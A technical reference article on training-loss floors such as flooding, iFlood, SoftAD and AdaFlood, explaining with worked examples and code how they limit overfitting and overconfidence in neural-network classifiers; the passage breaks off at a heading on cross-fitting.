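# Training-loss floors: keeping learned systems from overfitting and overconfidence

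## Why a training loss near zero can mean overconfidence

A training-loss floor is a rule that stops or reverses the training of a machine-learning model once the loss on its training data has fallen to a chosen level. A large neural network can fit every example in its training set. If training continues after that, the loss keeps falling, largely because the network's probabilities move closer to 0 and 1. When outcomes depend partly on chance, nothing in the input justifies probabilities that extreme. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) proposed the best-known remedy, flooding, in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* Flooding reverses training to raise the average loss whenever it drops below a set level.

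### Loss, error and calibration

In supervised learning, a data set pairs each input with a label, such as a photograph with the name of the object in it. A classifier computes a score for each possible label and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. With two labels and a single score z for the positive one, the positive label's probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With more labels, the softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The classifier's decision is the label with the highest probability.

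Cross-entropy, or negative log-likelihood, is the usual penalty. For a single example it equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the label that occurred. The penalty is 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when p is 0.5, 0.010 when p is 0.99 and 4.605 when p is 0.01. It has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can add more to the total penalty than hundreds of confident correct predictions.

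The training loss is the average penalty over the training data. The training error is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong, whatever its confidence. Test loss and test error are the same measures on examples the model wasn't trained on. Researchers say "validation" instead of "test" when they also use those examples to make choices, such as when to stop training.

Now suppose that 80% of inputs of a certain kind have a positive label, and that nothing else in the input helps to predict the label. A model that assigns probability q to the positive label has an expected loss of −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q) on these inputs.

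| Probability given to "positive" | Loss if positive | Loss if negative | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.500 | positive |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.929 | positive |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.908 | 1.382 | positive |

All three predictions lead to the same decision, which is wrong on 20% of new cases, but the expected loss nearly triples from the first row to the last. Even an uninformative prediction of 0.5 has a lower expected loss (0.693 nats) than a prediction of 0.99.

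The 0.500 nats in the first row are the irreducible loss, the expected loss of the best possible predictor. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits expected cross-entropy into the entropy of the true distribution (its built-in unpredictability) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For the prediction of 0.99, the sum is 0.500 + 0.429. Better training can remove the 0.429, but no model with the same inputs can have an expected loss below 0.500.

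A model is calibrated when its probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 turn out right. It is overconfident when its probabilities run higher than that. The common summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting n predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence and comparing each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

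ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

In the running example, a model that always gives 0.99 has an ECE of 19%, and one that always gives 0.8 has an ECE of zero. Guo and colleagues found values of roughly 4% to 10% on most of their image and text data sets. The highest among their image classifiers was 16.53%, for a 110-layer ResNet (a standard deep image network) on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

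Berta and colleagues note that binned estimates of ECE are biased. ECE also measures only calibration, which is one part of a model's quality. Suppose half the inputs are always positive and the other half are positive 60% of the time. A model that answers 0.8 for every input is perfectly calibrated but has an expected loss of 0.500, while a model that distinguished the two groups could reach 0.337. Berta and colleagues call the loss that remains after perfect recalibration the refinement error. It includes the irreducible loss and the loss from treating distinct cases alike.

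### Why the loss keeps falling after the last mistake

Training error reaches zero once the correct label has the highest score on every training example, but cross-entropy is still positive at that point. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) points out that cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when every correct label has probability one. The optimiser can therefore keep lowering the loss by raising the probabilities of correct labels that already rank highest.

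The easiest way to push the training loss toward zero is to make all the scores larger. In the two-label formula, a probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score of 1.386. Multiplying that score by 3.3 raises the probability to 0.99, and multiplying it by 5 raises it to 0.999. The decision stays the same because the sign of the score doesn't change. Each such multiplication lowers the loss on training examples that the model already classifies correctly.

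*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a result for linear classifiers whose training data a flat boundary can separate without mistakes. Under gradient descent, which lowers the loss in repeated small steps, the size of the weights grows like the logarithm of the number of steps t, and the training loss shrinks like 1/t. The loss never reaches zero, because that would take infinitely large weights. The direction of the weights, which alone determines the classifier's decisions, slowly approaches the one that gives the boundary the widest margin to the nearest training points. The theorem covers deep networks only in restricted cases, such as training a single layer after the others have settled. In the paper's experiment with a full convolutional network (the usual kind for images), the last layer's weights and the training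 loss still followed roughly the same curves.

Larger scores do harm when the training labels are partly random. In the 80% example, suppose the training inputs differ in incidental details that let a flexible model tell them apart. The model can then assign probability 0.99 to each example's recorded label, for a training loss of 0.010 nats and a training error of zero. If fresh labels are drawn for the same inputs, they match the recorded ones only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The expected loss on the fresh labels is 1.48 nats, about three times the irreducible loss, and the error rate is 32%, where 20% was possible.

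On a large data set, a training loss far below the irreducible loss is a sign that the model has memorised random noise in the labels. The same training loss of 0.010 may be appropriate when the input determines the label, as it nearly does for clear photographs of digits. Memorising noise does not always ruin predictions, and theorists study the exceptions as benign overfitting and double descent.

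### Three stages of overfitting

People use "overfitting" loosely for several things that happen at different times. Ishida and colleagues separate three of them in their first figure, using the first 80 epochs (passes through the training data) of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100.

In Stage A, training loss and test loss both fall, but training loss falls faster, so the gap between them widens. The model is still getting better on new data, so the gap alone is no reason to stop training.

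Stage B begins when the test loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling. The rise must be sustained, since a single bad epoch is weak evidence. It can be steep when a model sees a small data set many times. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), a language model with 336 million parameters trained on the same 7.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Korean web text 32 times. Its validation loss reached a minimum of 4.89 nats before the fifth epoch and ended at 7.61. Over that rise, in this single run, the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 15.

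Stage C, which lies inside stage B, is a training loss at or near zero. The training error has usually reached zero as well, and the training loss looks flat at the bottom of the plot. A logarithmic axis is useful because losses of 0.002 and 0.00003 look the same on a linear one, even though the scores behind them are still growing. Flooding acts directly on stage C.

Test loss can start rising well before training loss gets near zero. In the image experiment of Soudry and colleagues, validation loss was already rising between epochs 50 and 100, while the share of training images the network misclassified fell from 4% to 1.2%. Someone watching only for a training loss near zero would have noticed the problem late.

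### Why accuracy can improve while test loss worsens

Test error counts mistakes. Test loss depends also on how confident each mistake was, and the two measures can move in opposite directions for a long time. Soudry and colleagues followed their network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs:

| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
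| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Fewer mistakes remained at the end, but each one added far more to the validation loss. If the misclassified images accounted for all of that loss, they contributed about 4.2 nats each at epoch 50 and 13.3 at epoch 4,000. This means the probability assigned to the correct class on those images fell from roughly 1.5% to about two in a million. For the linear case, Soudry and colleagues prove that if the widest-margin boundary misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss must eventually grow at least as fast as a multiple of log t.

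They conclude that the rise "does not actually represent the model getting worse", and advise practitioners to use validation error to decide when to stop training. That advice is reasonable if people use only the model's decisions, but poor if they act on its probabilities, for instance by passing doubtful medical cases to a doctor. The table is also weaker evidence for very long training than it first seems, because nearly all of the gain in accuracy came by epoch 400. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, with training error at zero throughout, validation error changed by 0.02 percentage points.

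Guo and colleagues saw a similar split on CIFAR-100, where the test loss of a 110-layer ResNet rose late in training while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Dividing the scores of a network of this design by one constant, fitted on held-out images, cut its ECE from 12.67% to 0.96% without changing any of its decisions. Most of the measured miscalibration therefore came from the scale of the scores. Berta and colleagues describe the same pattern as refinement error continuing to fall after calibration error has begun to rise, which can make the epoch with the lowest validation loss a compromise that minimizes neither.

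Language models show the effect too. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) tracked a conventional model with one billion parameters through 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests kept improving after validation loss had started rising. These tests depend only on which option has the lowest loss. Loss rose on both correct and incorrect answers, but the gap between them kept widening. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), repeated training of the seven-billion-parameter model Olmo3-7B on worked reasoning drove the training loss towards zero. Validation loss rose and the model's predictions became more confident, yet its accuracy on reasoning benchmarks improved with every increase in the number of epochs. A rising test loss is therefore good evidence that a model's probabilities are getting worse,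 but only weak evidence that its decisions are.

A network can be highly accurate without being overconfident. Guo and colleagues linked miscalibration to larger networks and weaker regularisation (measures that restrain fitting), but said they could not claim that these caused it. Four years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found some families of image classifiers that were both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

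### Randomness in the data and ignorance in the model

A single predicted probability does not distinguish uncertainty due to chance (aleatoric) from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge (epistemic). For example, a coin known to be fair and a coin of completely unknown bias both get a probability of one half. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but could settle only the second in advance, by checking a dictionary.

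Irreducible loss comes only from randomness in the labels. In the 80% example, a learner that sees five labels has about a one-in-three chance of seeing five positives, and may then predict positives with near certainty because it has so little data. With 5,000 labels, the observed frequency will usually be within about a percentage point of 80%, and the expected loss will fall almost to 0.500, the lowest that more data can bring it.

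*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) found that repeated training on a limited set of mathematical text mainly reinforced tokens that were already easy to predict, while performance on the uncertain ones deteriorated. This does not by itself show that the model was memorising random variation. The tokens were grouped by the original model's confidence, so the uncertain group mixes tokens that nobody could predict with tokens that this model had not learned.

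What counts as chance also depends on what the model can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when the data contain one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added. The second measurement lowers the irreducible loss, but the learner then needs more data to find the boundary. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues more broadly that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can't distinguish all the concepts researchers use them for.

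*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes a case in which a hidden binary fact determines the outcome, but the ordinary data carry no information about that fact. The uncertainty stays at 0.693 nats however much of this data the learner collects, while a single observation of another kind removes it. A predictor given the hidden fact would have zero loss, so a test loss that stops falling as the data set grows does not prove that the remaining loss is due to chance.

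## Holding the average training loss above a set level

Flooding changes only the training objective. The model, the data and the optimiser (the routine that turns gradients into weight changes) stay the same. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss L, Ishida and colleagues minimise

L̃ = |L − b| + b

where b is the flood level, a small positive number that the user sets before training.

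### What happens at each step

The gradient, ∇L, lists how steeply the loss L changes with each weight, and each step of gradient descent moves the weights a short way against it. The gradient of the flooded objective is sign(L − b)·∇L, where b is the set level. Training proceeds as usual when L is above b, because the sign is +1, but when L is below b the sign is −1 and the same optimiser moves the weights in the direction that raises L. At exactly b the gradient is zero.

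In PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, this takes one extra line between computing the loss and computing its gradient:

```
loss = (loss - b).abs() + b
```

The final "+ b" doesn't affect the gradient, because b is a constant. It makes the flooded loss equal the ordinary loss whenever L is above b, so the logged training losses keep their usual meaning in that range.

*Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding* (Holland and Nakatani, 2023) illustrates the motion with a single weight x and the loss x²/2, starting at x = −2 with a floor of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1. Each downhill step multiplies x by 0.9, and after seven of them the loss has fallen from 2 to 0.458, which is below the floor. The eighth step therefore goes uphill, multiplying x by 1.1 and raising the loss to 0.554. The ninth lowers it to 0.448. After that, the loss never settles but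 stays between about 0.40 and 0.61.

The absolute value causes this jagged path. In ordinary training, the slope flattens as the loss nears its minimum, so the steps shrink on their own. At the floor, the slope is still substantial and only its sign changes, so the step size controls how far the loss swings. Halving the step size in this example would narrow the range to roughly 0.45–0.55.

### Reversing the gradient or only stopping it

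A simpler floor would replace L by max(L, b), an operation known as clipping. Above b it behaves exactly like flooding. Below b its value is constant, so the gradient is zero. With b = 0.10 the two rules compare as follows:

| Average loss L | Flooded value | Effect of a flooding step | Clipped value | Effect of a clipping step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | lowers L | 0.30 | lowers L |
| 0.16 | 0.16 | lowers L | 0.16 | lowers L |
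| 0.04 | 0.16 | raises L | 0.10 | none |

If every step uses the whole data set and the optimiser has no momentum, clipping stops changing the weights once the loss falls below b, which amounts to early stopping based on the training loss. Flooding keeps changing the weights while the loss stays roughly constant, and Ishida and colleagues expect this to move the weights to flatter regions of the loss.

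Clipping is a weak floor when training uses mini-batches (small random subsets of the data), as most training does. Batches with a loss above b still produce gradients that lower the loss, and batches below b produce no gradient to offset them. The average loss over the whole data set can therefore keep falling until every batch is below b. Flooding counteracts this by reversing the gradient on batches below b, which raises their loss.

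### The origin of the reversed step

Gradient reversal came out of positive-unlabelled learning, where the training loss could fall below zero. In this setting, some examples have a confirmed positive label and the rest have no label. A hospital might have records of patients with a confirmed disease and of patients whom nobody has tested.

The usual approach estimates the loss on negatives indirectly. Let π be the share of positives in the population, which the method assumes is known. Let R_u be the average loss from treating every unlabelled example as negative, and R_p the average loss from treating the confirmed positives as negative. The unlabelled pool contains positives in proportion π, so subtracting their contribution leaves the part due to true negatives:

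contribution of negatives = R_u − π·R_p

The estimate can be negative, even though the true value cannot, because the true value is an average of non-negative penalties. A flexible network can memorise the few confirmed positives, which makes R_p large, and classify nearly everything else as negative, which makes R_u small. With π = 0.5, R_u = 0.1 and R_p = 1.0, the estimate is −0.4. If the loss function has no upper limit, the optimiser can reduce the estimate without limit.

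Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, replace the estimate with max{0, R_u − π·R_p}. This formula clips the estimate at zero, but their training algorithm goes further and takes a step to raise the estimate when it falls below a tolerance −β for a batch, with the step size multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They tested the method on separating even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 confirmed positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. The uncorrected method began with a lower test loss than ordinary training on 100 positives and 50 negatives, but ended with a higher one. The corrected method, with β = 0 and γ = 1, ended with the lowest test loss of the three.

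Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, extended the non-negative correction and the reversed step to labels that only name a class the example does *not* belong to. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets*, applied such corrections to two unlabelled pools with different shares of positives. They objected that clipping discards the information in batches with negative estimates. They proposed instead either the absolute value, which reverses the step at full strength, or a "leaky" correction with an adjustable slope below zero.

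In their experiments, full reversal, which takes the absolute value, performed worse overall than clipping. With deep networks, clipping had the higher average accuracy in 10 of 12 settings, although several of the differences were small. On handwritten digits, the two were nearly equal when the pools differed most (95.15% for clipping, 95.19% for the absolute value). When the pools were most alike, clipping reached 88.11%, the absolute value 78.54% and the leaky correction 90.34%. The absolute-value model's accuracy had also fallen 11.7 percentage points since its best epoch, compared with 3.4 for clipping.

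These results suggest that full-strength reversal can be too strong, but they don't show whether this is true for flooding, where the floor serves a different purpose. In weakly supervised problems of this kind, the quantity being estimated cannot be negative, so a negative estimate must be wrong. In ordinary supervised learning, the average loss is already non-negative, and a value of 0.01 correctly measures the fit to the training data. Flooding keeps the loss above that value because the user judges so close a fit to be harmful, and no mathematical identity gives the right floor, b.

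### What mini-batches change

In the formula |L − b| + b, L is the loss on all the training data, but in practice the code applies the formula to one mini-batch at a time. If b = 0.10 and two batches have losses of 0.16 and 0.04, their average is 0.10, so the full-data objective is |0.10 − 0.10| + 0.10 = 0.10, its lowest possible value, and its gradient is zero. The batch-wise objective is 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 for each batch, and therefore also on average. Training takes a step to lower the loss on the first batch and a step to raise it on the second.

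Ishida and colleagues give the general relation. For M equal batches with losses L₁ to L_M and average L,

|L − b| + b ≤ (1/M) Σ (|L_m − b| + b)

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. The absolute value is convex because its graph is V-shaped. In the example, the deviations +0.06 and −0.06 cancel if we average them first, but add up if we take their absolute values first. The two sides are equal when no two batch losses lie on opposite sides of b. Early in training every batch loss is above b, so the two sides differ only once the loss gets close to b.

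Batch-wise flooding therefore minimises an upper bound on the intended objective, and it continues to affect training after the overall average loss has reached b. It lowers the loss on batches above b and raises it on batches below, which tends to bring the batch losses closer together. Most training code reshuffles the data every epoch, so the grouping of examples into batches is arbitrary.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *iFlood* that small batches make the discrepancy larger. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average loss of a random batch has a standard deviation of about 0.05 for batches of 16 and about 0.0125 for batches of 256. If these averages follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution around b, the batch-wise objective would exceed the full-data one by about 0.04 and 0.01 respectively. With one example per batch, flooding becomes a per-example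 floor, and Holland and Nakatani note that its gradients are then unbiased only for the upper bound.

### What an average floor leaves free

A floor on the average loss does not limit the model's confidence in any single prediction, because the full-data objective reaches its minimum whenever the average equals b, however the individual losses are distributed. If b is 0.1, two examples can each have a loss of 0.1, which means the model gives each correct label a probability of about 0.905. They can also have losses of 0 and 0.2, which correspond to probabilities of 1 and about 0.819.

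The average loss can meet the floor even when individual losses are very uneven. Suppose 99 of every 100 examples have a loss of zero and the other, perhaps a mislabelled image, has a loss of 3. The average is 0.03, which meets a floor of 0.03 even though the model is completely certain about 99% of its training data. Xie and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with this floor and found that a considerable portion of the images had losses far from 0.03.

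About 72% of random batches of 32 from this data set would contain none of the high-loss examples, so the steps on those batches would be reversed and raise the loss. *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* (2025) describes a different problem with mixed batches. If the well-learned examples bring a batch's average below b, the method reverses the gradients of every example in the batch, including those the model has not yet learned.

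The shape of cross-entropy makes this worse. For scores z₁ to z_K and correct class y, the loss is −z_y + ln Σ e^(z_k). Its derivative with respect to the correct score z_y is p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct class. The size of the push on that score is therefore 1 − p, whether the step goes downhill or uphill. Consider a batch of three examples with an average loss of 0.267 and a floor of 0.30:

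| Probability of correct class | Loss | Push on correct score (1 − p) | Share of total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 16.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 83.2% |

The batch's average loss is below the floor, so the step lowers the model's scores for the correct labels on all three examples. It pushes hardest on the half-learned example and barely at all on the memorised one, even though the model's confidence on the memorised example brought the average down. If the half-learned example's score of 0.5 reflects real randomness in the label, lowering it makes the prediction worse.

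This calculation treats the scores as if the optimiser could set each one separately. In a real network they share weights, so a step taken for one example changes the scores of others. An uphill step that shrinks the last layer's weights, for example, lowers the confidence of every prediction. Flooding can therefore moderate overconfidence even though its direct effect on memorised examples is tiny. On CIFAR-10, Holland and Nakatani measured a gap between test and training loss of 3.27 nats after ordinary training and 1.24 after flooding. The flood levels they selected averaged only 0.05, so the higher training loss can explain little of that difference, and most of it must come from a lower test loss.

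### Running flooding in practice

The loss in the code must be an average over examples. A summed loss depends on the number of examples in the batch, so a fixed b would set a different floor for each batch size. If a batch is too large for one machine and the code splits it into pieces, applying the extra line to each piece mistakenly puts a floor under each piece instead of the whole batch. To keep the floor under the whole batch, the code can compute ordinary gradients and losses for all the pieces, average them, and reverse the averaged gradient if the averaged loss is below b.

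Larger batches bring the objective closer to the formula, but no batch size is best for every purpose. Ishida and colleagues used batches of 100 for their experiments on synthetic data, and Xie and colleagues used 128 for most of their image experiments. In principle, a batch size of one gives the per-example floor without a new formula, but Xie and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 and concluded that it is impractical for training.

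An optimiser with momentum moves along a decaying sum of past gradients, so it responds to a reversal with a delay. Ishida and colleagues used a decay factor of 0.9 for their image benchmarks. With that factor, if the gradient flips after keeping a constant size and direction for a long time, the sum still points downhill for six steps before turning uphill on the seventh. The loss can therefore drop below the floor when it first arrives. Later, when batch losses fall both above and below the floor, momentum averages their opposing gradients and smooths the motion.

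Adam, another common optimiser, also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient's typical size. The estimate uses squared gradients, so reversing a gradient doesn't change it. Adam can enlarge steps when all gradients are small, but it doesn't change the relative influence of examples within a batch. Kiryo and colleagues report that with adaptive optimisers like Adam, their algorithm is insensitive to γ, the factor meant to weaken the reversed step. Scaling the gradient alone may therefore do little to make the reversal gentler.

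**Other penalties.** Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, belongs outside the absolute value, so that the objective is |L − b| + b + penalty, where L is the cross-entropy alone and b is the floor. If the penalty were inside, a cross-entropy of 0.03 and a penalty of 0.08 would add up to 0.11. With a floor of 0.10, training would keep lowering the cross-entropy even though it is already well under the floor. Once the sum dropped below 0.10, the reversed gradient would also act on the penalty and make the weights larger. PyTorch's built-in weight decay already stays outside the absolute value, because the optimiser applies it after the code has computed the gradient.

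Flooding does not make weight decay redundant. Holland and Nakatani trained without weight decay, at fixed step sizes, and the overall size of the weights tended to grow under every method they compared, including flooding. Ishida and colleagues combined flooding with weight decay on several image data sets. For one network, the best flood level without early stopping was zero, which means no flooding.

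Changing the training labels or inputs also changes the effect of a given b. Label smoothing, for example, might give the recorded class in a ten-class problem a target of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The lowest possible cross-entropy against that target is 0.50, so a floor of 0.10 would never take effect. Dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and random changes to the images also usually raise the training loss and can keep it above the floor.

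**The training curve.** A plot should show the ordinary loss L, recorded before the extra line changes it. The flooded value can never be below b, so it hides every dip beneath the floor. L should fall as in any other run until it reaches b, and then fluctuate around that level until training ends. Some useful readings of the plot are:

- If L never reaches b, the floor has had no effect, and the run is equivalent to ordinary training.
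- If L stays far below b, the code may be applying the floor to a sum that includes other penalties.
- If L swings widely around b, the learning rate may be too high or the batches too small.

The training error does not have to rise with the training loss. Ishida and colleagues chose flood levels by validation accuracy, and at those levels their networks often still classified every training example correctly. In most of their image experiments, the test loss fell, rose and then fell again, so a rise soon after L reaches the floor does not show that flooding has failed. A fixed b holds the loss in one range for the rest of the run, but *Jitter* (2021) argues that the best range is likely to change during training.

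The weights also keep changing. Xie and colleagues found that gradients at the end of training were noticeably larger under flooding than under their per-example floor. Lowering the learning rate towards the end makes these changes smaller, but the final model still depends partly on when training stops. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of test accuracy across repeated runs was 0.29 percentage points with flooding and 0.16 without it, so an improvement of a few tenths of a point in a single run is weak evidence that the floor helped.

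## Giving each training example its own floor

An average floor can hold even when the model is certain about most of its training data and badly wrong about the rest. Xie and colleagues remove this freedom in iFlood (short for "individual flood"), which applies the flooding formula to each example before averaging:

L̃ = (1/N) Σ (|ℓ_i − b| + b)

Here ℓ_i is the loss on example i, N is the number of examples and b is one floor shared by all of them. Each example's gradient keeps its sign when ℓ_i is above b and flips when ℓ_i is below b, so a single step can lower the loss on some examples in a batch while raising it on others. In PyTorch, the code has to ask for the separate losses and average them only at the end:

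```
losses = F.cross_entropy(scores, labels, reduction="none")
loss = ((losses - b).abs() + b).mean()
```

An example's cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the recorded label, so the loss equals the floor b when p is exp(−b). If p is higher, the loss is below b and the gradient is reversed. iFlood therefore discourages probabilities above 0.970 when b is 0.03, above 0.905 when b is 0.1 and above 0.607 when b is 0.5. It doesn't constrain how the model divides the remaining probability among the other labels.

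In the previous section's three-example batch, a floor of 0.30 corresponds to a ceiling of 0.741 on the correct answer's probability. Flooding lowered the correct score on all three examples, whereas iFlood lowers it on the examples at 0.999 and 0.9 and raises it on the half-learned example at 0.5. The size of each push is still 1 − p, so the memorised example gets a push of only 0.001. iFlood pushes much harder if it is active from the start of training, because an example's loss then falls to the floor at p = 0.741, where the push is 0.259. Switching it on after the model has memorised the data would probably do much less.

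### Why flooding gives different models on different runs

Xie and colleagues introduced iFlood because they found flooding unstable. A model with a loss of b on every example and one with losses split evenly between zero and 2b both have an average loss of b, the floor that flooding sets. If a loss of 2b is high enough to mean a wrong answer, the model with uneven losses will usually do worse on new data. Xie and colleagues concede that real training would not end at such extremes.

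To measure the effect, they compared ten models per method. For each pair of models, they took half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities on each training example, then averaged over the examples. The resulting distance is zero when the predictions are identical and one when they disagree completely. SST-2 is a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, and QQP is a set of question pairs that may be duplicates.

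| Data set | Average distance: ordinary | Flooding | iFlood | Spread of test accuracy: ordinary | Flooding | iFlood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0003 | 0.0221 | 0.0053 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0028 | 0.0236 | 0.0165 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| SST-2 | 0.0084 | 0.0193 | 0.0099 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| QQP | 0.0173 | 0.0321 | 0.0175 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The spread is the standard deviation across runs, in percentage points. The low distances for ordinary training mean little, because models that have memorised the same labels will agree on the training data even if they differ on other data. Comparing flooding with iFlood is fairer because both keep the loss above zero, and flooding's distances are 1.4 to 4.2 times as large as iFlood's. The accuracy figures show the same pattern but are weaker evidence, since a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain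 by roughly a quarter.

When Xie and colleagues raised b on CIFAR-10, training accuracy dropped drastically under flooding but stayed level under iFlood until b passed about 0.60. This is consistent with the fact that a loss below ln 2 (about 0.693) gives the recorded label more than half the probability, so an example held at any floor below ln 2 is still classified correctly. Flooding applies the floor to the average loss, and an average of 0.60 doesn't guarantee that any single example is classified correctly.

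### Softening the reversal

iFlood still flips each gradient at full strength, so an example whose loss hovers around b gets full-sized steps in alternating directions. Holland and Nakatani replace the flip with a gradual change in a method they call soft ascent-descent, or SoftAD. With a shared floor θ, they minimise

θ + (1/n) Σ ρ(ℓ_i − θ), where ρ(x) = √(x² + 1) − 1

For small x, ρ(x) is close to x²/2, which is smooth at zero, and for large x it grows like |x|. Differentiating it multiplies each example's ordinary gradient by x/√(x² + 1), where x = ℓ_i − θ. With a floor of 0.1, the multipliers are:

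| Loss on the example | iFlood | SoftAD |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1 | 0.980 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.669 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −1 | −0.050 |
| 0.001 | −1 | −0.099 |

Cross-entropy is never negative, so x can't go below −θ. At this floor, SoftAD's uphill steps are therefore at most about a tenth as strong as an ordinary step. In the previous section's one-weight example, flooding kept the loss bouncing between 0.40 and 0.61. With the SoftAD update, the loss instead moves smoothly to the floor of 0.5 and stays there.

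SoftAD also changes training above the floor. An example with a loss of 0.2 keeps only a tenth of its ordinary gradient, while one with a loss of 5, perhaps a mislabelled image, keeps nearly all of it, so hard examples count for relatively more than in ordinary training. Holland and Nakatani chose a bounded multiplier to limit the influence of extreme losses. Such losses do have less influence than they would under a penalty on the squared distance from the floor, which would give the example at 5 a multiplier proportional to 4.9. Dividing x by a scale σ adjusts how gradually the multiplier changes. As σ shrinks towards zero, the multipliers approach those of iFlood.

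### Why one shared height fails

A shared per-example floor has a problem that softening doesn't solve. In the earlier example with 80% positive labels, the best predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 every time and has an average loss of 0.500. Using that average as a shared floor gives:

| Recorded label | Share of examples | Loss of the best predictor | Probability of recorded label at a floor of 0.5 | Resulting probability of "positive" |
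|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 80% | 0.223 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| negative | 20% | 1.609 | 0.607 | 0.393 |

The floor pulls the recorded label's probability towards 0.607 in both cases. This is too low for the positive examples and well above the correct 0.2 for the negative ones.

Suppose first that the model can tell the training inputs apart by incidental details, and so can meet the floor on each one. If fresh labels are drawn for the same inputs, its expected loss is 0.638 nats. This is much lower than the 1.48 nats of the model that assigned 0.99 to every recorded label, though still above the irreducible 0.500. But its decisions are no better. It still picks the recorded label every time, including on the 20% of examples where "positive" was the more likely label, so its error rate on fresh labels is still 32%.

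A model that can't tell the inputs apart has to give them all the same prediction, and the shared floor makes that prediction worse than the one from ordinary training. The iFlood objective is minimised by predicting "positive" with probability 0.607, which has an expected loss of 0.587, whereas ordinary training gives 0.8. Flooding with a floor of 0.5 on the full-data average would not change the prediction of 0.8, because its average loss is 0.5.

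No other shared height fixes this, because the positive and negative examples need different floors. For labels that are wrong at a known rate α, Xie and colleagues derive a floor of b = −ln(1 − α), which is 0.223 when α is 20%. This suits the positive examples, but it also pulls the model's probability for "negative" towards 0.8 on the negative ones. A floor of 1.609 would suit the negative examples but pull the model's probability for "positive" down to 0.2 on the positive ones.

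### Setting the floor from held-out loss

Bae, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *AdaFlood*, replace the shared b with a separate floor θ_i for each example:

L̃ = (1/N) Σ (|ℓ_i − θ_i| + θ_i)

Each floor θ_i is estimated from the loss of an auxiliary model that did not train on example i. If that model has learned the 80% frequency, the floors are 0.223 for positive labels and 1.609 for negative ones, which match the table. A main model that always predicts 0.8 then has a loss exactly equal to the floor on every example.

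Real data sets vary in the same way. Bae and colleagues found that most held-out losses on CIFAR-10 were at or below about 0.5, but those on CIFAR-100 were widely spread even without added label noise. They also followed three CIFAR-10 images through training: an easy one, one labelled "horse" that models usually classify as a cow, and a picture of a rat labelled "cat", since the data set has no class for rats. iFlood brought all three losses to its floor of 0.03, while AdaFlood let the loss on the easy image approach zero and kept it higher on the other two.

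The loss used to set an example's floor has to come from a model that hasn't seen that example, because a flexible network memorises wrong labels along with right ones. Bae and colleagues demonstrated this on synthetic data containing typical examples, unusually scattered examples and examples with flipped labels. A small network trained on the data ended with low losses on all three kinds, so its losses could not be used to identify the wrong labels. When they instead trained the network on a second data set from the same source, its losses on the flipped examples in the first set stayed high.

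#### Cross-fitting

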